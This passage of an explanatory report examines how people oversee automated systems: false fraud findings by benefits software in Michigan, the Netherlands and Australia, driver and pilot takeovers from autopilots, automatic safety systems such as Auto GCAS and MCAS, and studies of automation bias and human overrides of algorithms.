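The penalty was for deliberate deception, but the software couldn't distinguish a lie from a mistake. It also relied on people reading messages about benefits they no longer received, so a missed message was poor evidence of fraud. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, a questionnaire appeared in her online account. She didn't reply, and she admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's e-mails. In May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud because she hadn't replied, and asked her to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

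Her case was not fully automatic either, because an examiner had reviewed her file and opened the investigation. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to let the software recommend a decision and have an examiner make it. But under CSG's design, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. The firm also wanted to change staff's reluctance to find fraud, which came from their belief that such findings were too harsh on claimants. Given the later error rates, that reluctance was probably useful.

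A former director who led the policy unit testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. The agency's director switched off the automatic findings 22 months after the launch. In a later opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that she did so after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

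### Error rates with and without staff

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a state review found 93% of the automatic fraud findings it examined were wrong. This widely quoted figure was interim, and the Associated Press (2017) reported that it was based on 22,427 cases. The final figures, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are somewhat lower for cases decided by computer alone.

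| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random, so we can't conclude that investigators halved the error rate. Cases in the second group involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The first group probably contained more people who had never seen the questionnaire, all of whom the software treated as frauds. The investigators may have started with stronger cases.

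The boundary between the groups is also unclear. In another plaintiff's case, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the record showed the word "batch", which marked automatic changes, beside steps taken seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to, and so still owed money, but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85% is therefore an error rate for accusations of fraud, and the error rate for findings of overpayment would be lower.

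Even so, reviewers overturned nearly 10,000 findings in which an investigator had taken part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review of these cases, reports that in 72% of the reversals to that point, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. Staff who made fraud findings followed the same decision rules as the software, so they had little chance of catching an error in the rules.

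Judges caught far more, upholding only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them and reversing, dismissing, changing or returning the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But the agency counted only 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals, compared with 62,784 in its review that nobody had appealed, so appeals dealt with about 7% of the total. The backlog of all benefit appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

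An appeal didn't necessarily stop collection. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes a man who learned in December 2014 that the agency claimed he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before resolving his protest. In September it declared its findings void and returned the money. He sued, and in January 2024 a judge approved a settlement of about $20 million for more than 3,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024).

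### Dutch officials who didn't know why the model had flagged a family

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration used a risk model to score applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

An official in that position knows that something may be wrong but not what to check, and she can't tell whether the reason for the score is a bad one. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this use of nationality was discriminatory and unlawful.

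Both the model and decisions made by people contributed to the affair. Many families came under suspicion because investigators were looking into an entire childcare agency. The tax administration also read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of her own contribution could have to repay a full year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, after tens of thousands of families had suffered.

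Dutch officials had a formal role in the decisions, but their review could not work because they did not have the reason for each flag and were not free to demand less than the full amount.

### Why these errors lasted so much longer than trading errors

Knight Capital's faulty software ran for 45 minutes. The firm was losing its own money, so it had every reason to stop as soon as it understood what was happening. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and its errors brought money in. Payments from people who owed nothing looked the same to the department as payments from people who did, and it counted both as savings.

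Robodebt's damage built up slowly. The scheme claimed an average of about A$34 million a month, an amount Knight lost, on average, every three minutes or slightly more, ignoring the difference between currencies. Robodebt did so much damage because the government took 52 months to stop it.

Access to evidence also matters. A broker's own records show what it has bought and sold, but neither benefits agency had the weekly pay figures it needed, so someone had to get them from employers. When Michigan's agency tried in 2017, it often struggled to get employers to comply. MiDAS had given individual claimants, who had no official powers, ten days to answer its questions.

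Regular audits could have given the agency, at little expense, the kind of feedback that trading firms get from their losses. If the error rate was already 85% in the first week, a check of ten random computer-only findings would probably have found eight or nine that were wrong. A circuit breaker could then have halted new findings automatically if, for instance, more than two in ten were wrong. The auditors would have had to gather their own evidence, because following the same rules as MiDAS would have led them to approve almost everything.

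### Should software grant benefits and leave refusals to people?

One response to these cases is to let software approve a claim by itself but allow only a person to refuse one, stop a payment or declare a debt. Michigan has adopted part of this idea, with a law that forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

The main attraction is that people would review far fewer cases. About 20 full-time staff could have reviewed the roughly 3,100 MiDAS-era fraud findings a month, at an hour each. Michigan processed 5.8 million claims between March 2020 and June 2022, according to FOX 47 News. Spending an hour on every claim would have taken about 1,400 people, although refusals would also have multiplied during the pandemic.

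The obvious risk of granting benefits automatically is wrongful payment. In April 2020, the leaders of Michigan's unemployment agency gave the governor's office a choice between paying quickly and limiting overpayments, according to Michigan Public (2021). An audit later estimated overpayments of $3.9 billion. Another audit put payments to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible at $10.2 billion, about a quarter of the $39.9 billion paid during the pandemic, Bridge Michigan reported. These figures don't isolate the effect of automatic grants, because the agency had also used eligibility rules that the federal government had not authorised. Slower payment also caused harm, as some people were already going weeks or even months without income, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *Audit finds $3.9B in UIA overpayments*.

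A wrongful grant can also hurt the person who receives it. Bridge Michigan reported in July 2021 that 648,000 people in Michigan might have to repay benefits after the state changed its rules. Many had presumably spent the money on rent and food. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund for workers whom the agency ordered to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals. An agency that grants claims automatically should decide beforehand who will pay for its mistakes. If a claimant answered every question truthfully, there is a good case for letting her keep the money.

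Delay can harm claimants even when software refuses no one. Suppose software grants the easy claims and sends the doubtful ones to an official, and the agency pays nothing on those until the official decides. A claimant who waits two months goes without income for two months, just as if the software had temporarily refused her claim. To avoid this, the agency would have to pay doubtful claims during the wait, perhaps up to a limit.

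If the benefit is $300 a week and the limit is four weeks, the agency risks $1,200 on each doubtful claim. If 30% of these claims turn out to be invalid and it recovers nothing, it loses an average of $360 a claim. In return, the other 70% of claimants get their money on time. Paying them a month late would restore the $1,200, but it wouldn't reverse an eviction. A short hold with a fixed end date is easier to justify when the doubt is about the claimant's identity, because the money might go to a thief instead of the person entitled to it.

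Having a person review refusals helps only if that person can do more than repeat the software's reasoning. The cases in Michigan and the Netherlands suggest that officials need to see why the software flagged a case, have the power to obtain new evidence, and be able to disagree without extra work. The burden of proof should stay with the agency, which has more power to get records than the claimant. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency not collect a debt while someone is reviewing or disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it. This would reduce the harm from errors that officials miss.

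Even careful officials would have struggled to catch Robodebt's errors if their instructions had told them to treat averaged income as proof. The best time for human approval was before launch, as it was for Knight's new code. Lawyers identified the problem with averaging in 2014, but the scheme could go ahead without anyone answering their advice. The Royal Commission recommended that cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether a new policy needs a change in the law, and that agencies publish the rules their software follows so that outside experts can examine them. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process, so ministers considering a similar scheme should now see lawyers' objections before anyone receives a debt notice.

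## Can a person take over from an autopilot in time?

A pilot or driver may have only a few seconds to correct an automatic system that has needed no help for hours, while an official reviewing a benefit claim can put it aside until tomorrow. Engineers call the transfer of control from a running system to a person a handover, and many safety plans for aircraft and cars depend on it working.

### The rare, hard cases

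In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge explained why handovers are difficult, drawing mostly on chemical plants and similar industries. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After years of watching an automatic system, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. He will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is harder than the task he used to practise.

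He also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to act immediately must rely on what he can see at a glance.

Monitoring an autopilot is also hard. Experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

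Bainbridge's remedy depends on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the operator has several minutes to think, he can do it by hand. A well-drilled response may gain time in faster failures, but a failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the plant should not be built. An aircraft in flight is a difficult case because the crew cannot shut it down while they work out what is wrong.

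She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. Her paper argues from earlier studies rather than a new experiment, but it has held up well. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable without removing the problems she described.

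### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
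|---|---|
| 0 | The co-pilots had to fly by hand, without reliable airspeed readings |
| About 10 | The pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees |
| 46 | A stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds |
| About 90 | The captain returned, with the aircraft already stalled |
| 263 | The aircraft hit the sea |

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), a summary of the official French investigation, gives the times of the autopilot's disconnection, the captain's return and the impact. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died (AeroSafety World, 2012).

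About a second after the autopilot disconnected, one co-pilot announced that he had the controls. But he pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The investigators put his reaction down to startle and emotional shock, according to a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying Air France Flight 447 mostly kept it raised. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The pilots acted before they understood the problem, as did Knight Capital's engineers, who spread a fault to seven more servers while trying to repair it.

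The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. For the last three minutes the crew had working engines and controls, but they never diagnosed the stall. The automatic system failed in a confusing way, although Bainbridge had asked for such systems to fail obviously. Its stall warning misled the crew by stopping when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data, and starting again when the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

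We can't tell from one accident how often handovers fail. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings on the same family of aircraft and kept control. AVweb also notes that the authorities knew the probes could ice up but had not made airlines replace them. Better probes might have prevented the handover.

### How quickly drivers take control

Researchers can repeat a handover thousands of times in a simulated car, which they can't do with an air crash. The participant, often reading or using a phone, sits in the car as it drives itself until it issues a takeover request, such as a beep with a dashboard message. Takeover time is the time from that request until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button.

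For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a driving simulator at 70 mph. Drivers were asked to take over from the autopilot at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, in normal motorway traffic with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and were slower when they had been doing something else, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

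*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so individual times must have varied even more.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or tablet, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
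| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and unoccupied | 1.19 seconds slower |
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request by sound, compared with a visual message alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of available time has more support, and it affects how we should interpret the other results. Drivers who have more time to respond take longer, so a slow response may reflect a choice. Drivers in the condition that averaged 19.79 seconds had a 60-second countdown. Some of the people who needed more than 20 seconds in Eriksson and Stanton's test could probably have responded much faster in an emergency.

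Designers shouldn't rely on the 2.72-second average takeover time. Some drivers take much longer, and Zhang and colleagues found that times also varied more in conditions where the average was slower. A car that gives everyone three seconds would leave many drivers without enough time.

People may also take over faster in simulators than they would on an ordinary journey, because participants know that a request is coming and many face several in an hour. A driver who hasn't had a takeover request in six months is more like Bainbridge's operator. The result for second takeovers suggests that recent practice shortens takeover time by about a second.

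Results from real cars vary too. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These figures are weak evidence of how quickly ordinary motorists would take over, because manufacturers' test drivers are trained to watch the road and expect trouble.

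### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

The Air France co-pilot had the controls almost immediately but never understood the situation. In cars, there is also a delay between taking the controls and understanding the situation, although it is usually shorter. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath measured several steps of a takeover separately in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator, where the automated car travelled at 120 km/h on a German motorway. Some drove by hand, some monitored the automation, and others read articles or played Tetris on a tablet. The table gives the times by which 90% of the heavily distracted drivers had completed each step.

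| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

The slower drivers could therefore be in charge of the car for several seconds before they had checked their speed or what was behind them. At 120 km/h, the car travels 33 metres every second. A driver who hasn't looked in the mirror can hardly know whether the next lane is clear, although looking doesn't prove that the driver has understood the situation. Distracted drivers made these checks up to five seconds later than people who had been driving by hand in the same situation. Drivers who had only monitored the automation were also slower than the manual drivers, so watching the road didn't fully prepare them to take over.

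The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) found a similar problem with more everyday distractions. It analysed 87 people in simulators at two universities, who watched films, did puzzles, drank water or moved cotton balls as if eating popcorn. The car then asked them to take over because of roadworks ahead or because a traffic jam was clearing.

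Average takeover times were about three to five seconds, but the slowest was 24.4 seconds, by someone reading a magazine. The researchers warn that a short takeover time can mean the driver hasn't properly stopped the other activity. Some people started driving with a pen still in their hand. At one site, only 12% fully stopped playing a game on a handheld phone when they took over, and some left music playing on the phone while they drove. Eye-tracking showed that participants rarely checked their mirrors after a request to take over.

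The Department for Transport's report cites an experiment on how long people take to understand a traffic scene. Participants watched clips of traffic on a three-lane road and then reconstructed where the cars had been. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of viewing to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. Reconstructing a whole scene from memory is harder than staying in lane, so many takeovers will be safe with less knowledge of the traffic. A driver who suddenly has to change lanes will need to know more about the traffic than a driver who stays in lane.

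### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157 sets international requirements for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. When such a car approaches a predictable situation it can't handle, it must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down and stops by itself.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time. It is also longer than the six to seven seconds in which 90% of the distracted drivers in the German study had their hands and feet in place, but shorter than the 12 to 15 seconds they needed to check a mirror and the speedometer. The rule therefore gives most people time to take the wheel, but some will do so without knowing much about the traffic around them.

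The automatic stop works well for a driver who has fallen asleep. If the driver doesn't respond, the regulation requires the car to stop, whereas a simpler design would leave it moving with nobody in control. However, a car stopped in a motorway lane can still cause a crash. The stop also helps less when a driver grabs the wheel after four seconds without noticing the lorry beside him.

The regulation originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at the lower speed and 360 metres at the higher one. It can often detect a motorway exit from that far away, but it can't detect a crate falling from a lorry that early. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to take emergency action itself.

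A longer warning isn't always better, because a driver asked to take over much too early may see no reason for the request and dismiss it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the driver, the speed and how the researchers judged success. One study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. In the studies the reviewers compared, the recommended warning exceeded the average takeover time by about six seconds, more than twice the takeover time itself. They propose that the car predict how long its particular driver needs and add a margin. This is sensible, but it depends on predicting the driver's response before the emergency, which they acknowledge needs more research.

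Some cars on sale give far less warning. In track and road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars with driver assistance prompted the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who waited for that prompt would almost certainly be too late. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites researchers who found that drivers almost never regained stable control in some situations, and who recommended that the car stop without waiting for the driver.

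### The test driver in Tempe

When an automated car alerts its driver to take over, the driver at least knows when to look up. In March 2018, Uber was testing an automated car whose safety driver had to notice problems without an alert. One night in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

According to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous movements, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact.

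Even then the car didn't brake hard. Because of false alarms, Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to let the software check the hazard or the driver take over. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. She began to steer just before impact and braked after it.

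That one-second pause was shorter than almost any average takeover time in the driving studies, and the safety driver didn't know it had begun. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

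The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management. The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one and rarely reviewed the video that would have shown drivers using their phones. Office workers can start accepting a computer's answers unchecked, a habit known as automation bias. This driver's job was harder in one respect, because for most of the journey she had no answer to check. A second person or a camera that sounded an alarm when she looked away would have helped, but it still would not have been sensible to leave emergency braking to her.

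### Systems that act when the pilot doesn't

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they pass out in a tight turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. Spoken warnings do little for an unconscious pilot. In 2014, the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

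In footage released in 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn and his aircraft dived towards the desert. His instructor shouted at him from another aircraft to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the student's aircraft up. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots and at least ten aircraft. Nobody can prove that all those pilots would have died without it, but it acts so late that few could have recovered by themselves.

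The designers also limited false activations by making the system act late. They ranked their requirements so that the system should first do no harm, then not get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. It therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. A pilot flying low on purpose rarely triggers it, and he can override it if he does. Some crashes that an earlier manoeuvre would have prevented will still happen, but the designers accepted this because pilots would have switched off a system they found annoying.

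Airliners have a collision-avoidance system that gives pilots instructions but has traditionally left the flying to them. When two aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the jet's system instructed them to climb, while the cargo aircraft's system instructed its crew to descend.

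The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed its onboard collision-avoidance system, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the systems' first instructions, killing 71 people. The controller was handling the traffic alone and didn't know what instructions the systems had given. The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed those instructions.

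The German investigators also found that the rules weren't clear enough about whose instruction took priority. Pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller contradicts it. A person who can override a machine may have less information than the machine does, and 36 seconds is too short to work out which is right. Airbus has since offered an autopilot that flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself, which removes the pilot's delay but still lets the pilot intervene.

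Garmin's automatic landing system takes over for much longer. It can choose an airport, fly there, contact controllers by radio and land. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported its first use in an emergency, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure, which can make people pass out at altitude. The system engaged and landed the aircraft near Denver.

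The operator said that the two pilots had remained conscious and capable throughout, although early reports suggested that they had been incapacitated, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, as heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* explains. So the landing showed that the system can bring a real aircraft down safely, but the pilots could have taken over if it had made a mistake. The unnecessary activation did little harm in this case. The aircraft landed at an unplanned time and flew on to Oklahoma City the next day, according to Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025).

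### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used a switch on the control column to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew didn't know it existed.

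Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and deal with it in about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator years before the crash. The four-second figure resembles the average takeover times for cars and has the same weakness. The Lion Air captain responded to the nose movements quickly and repeatedly, but he didn't work out their cause while also dealing with other false warnings from the same sensor. A different crew had experienced the same fault on that aircraft the previous night and stopped the movements by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

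After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of that procedure. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing another false sensor reading switched off the motor but couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand because the aircraft was flying too fast. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

MCAS, the systems that saved F-16 pilots, and the system that landed the King Air all acted without approval. They differed in the information they acted on and in what a mistaken activation would do.

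| System | What it acts on | Effect of a mistaken activation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The predicted flight path compared with a terrain map | A brief, unwanted climb |
| Garmin's automatic landing | A button, loss of cabin pressure or an inactive pilot | An unplanned landing |
| A car's stop under Regulation 157 | A driver who hasn't responded for ten seconds | A stopped car in traffic |
| The original MCAS | One sensor, which could fail undetected | A nose forced down repeatedly, possibly near the ground |

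Relying on a single sensor was so dangerous because of the worst outcome in the last row. A car that stops because of one faulty camera has at least moved towards a safer state, but an aircraft just after take-off has very little height to lose. So software should have much better evidence before it pushes the nose down.

MCAS made the error worse by activating again after each correction by the pilot, whereas Auto GCAS performs one manoeuvre and returns control. A limit on the total movement MCAS could command would have capped the harm from a bad reading even if nobody had diagnosed it. A similar gap let Citigroup's basket order through, because the limits applied to each part of the order and not to the total.

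The other automatic systems act when the person is absent, unconscious or out of time, and their users know they exist. MCAS overrode alert pilots who were flying correctly and had never heard of it. Telling the pilots about it would have helped, since the previous night's crew found the right switch even without an explanation. But the Ethiopian crash suggests that knowing about MCAS was a poor safeguard on its own.

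When US regulators cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, MCAS still acted without the pilots' approval. Boeing had changed it to compare both sensors and do nothing if they disagreed. It would also act only once each time the nose rose too high, and never push the nose down harder than a pilot could counter by pulling on the control column. The regulators also required every MAX pilot to train on it.

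## How well do people check a machine's recommendations?

Unlike pilots or drivers in an emergency, radiologists, judges and finance managers may have minutes or even days to check a machine's recommendation. They still accept many wrong recommendations and overrule many right ones, so extra time solves only part of the problem.

### Three reasons why reviewers miss errors

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked. Each image came with a suggested rating from a simulated AI product, which the radiologists believed was real. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40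 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. But when the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists misjudged four in five images, even though they could see each image themselves.

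Experience sometimes keeps people from being swayed by a machine's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a bulging blood vessel that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans with these false marks as clear when they worked without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when they worked with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clear both times.

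The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Many approval screens discourage corrections in this way, because accepting takes one click while rejecting means writing a reason or redoing the task.

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on an identification task, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone beat 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but seeing its answers didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they gave those answers too little weight.

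A second reason is that people become less vigilant over time. In 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. A manager who watches an agent's activity log has much the same job. A manager who must answer each request has more to do, but catch rates also fell over time in Anthropic's approval test.

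The third reason is the prevalence effect. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired, partly because they stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before reporting one. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

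Something similar seems to happen in hospitals. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) collected 758 mammograms from ordinary Swedish screening, where cancer is rare, but half of the women in their sample had cancer. They then had radiologists read the images again as a single set, without telling them how many cancers it contained.

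| Setting | Cancers caught | Healthy women wrongly recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 2% |
| Set in which half had cancer | 81% | 33% |

Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, because the radiologists in the two settings were different people and only the original group could see patients' biopsy history and reported symptoms. But the researchers think the later group gradually realised how common cancer was and lowered their threshold for reporting it.

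As an agent becomes more reliable, each review of its actions prevents fewer errors, both because there are fewer errors to catch and because the prevalence effect lowers the share that reviewers catch. If errors become ten times rarer and the catch rate drops from 81% to 61%, the average review prevents about a thirteenth as many errors as before.

### When people overrule the machine

A reviewer who rejects a recommendation may have information that the machine lacks, or may be wrong. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined which was more common among managers at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

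The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and passed over a higher-rated one. Managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. The researchers then measured how long the new employees stayed, which mattered because half of them left within about 99 days and the companies had spent weeks training them. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time, even when compared with other managers at the same location.

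To test whether those managers just had unusually weak green applicants that month, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who started work there later. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The exceptions didn't produce noticeably faster workers either. The companies had no records of job offers, so some green applicants who seemed to have been passed over may have turned the job down. The pattern still suggests that many managers would have hired better by trusting their own impressions less.

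Bail decisions are harder to study, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this with data from a large US city where cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Some judges release more people than others, so the defendants released by lenient judges help show what those jailed by stricter judges would have done. The paper compares each judge with the risk algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge doesn't look worse merely for being more lenient.

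When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, judges' discretion raised the share of defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

Both groups of judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

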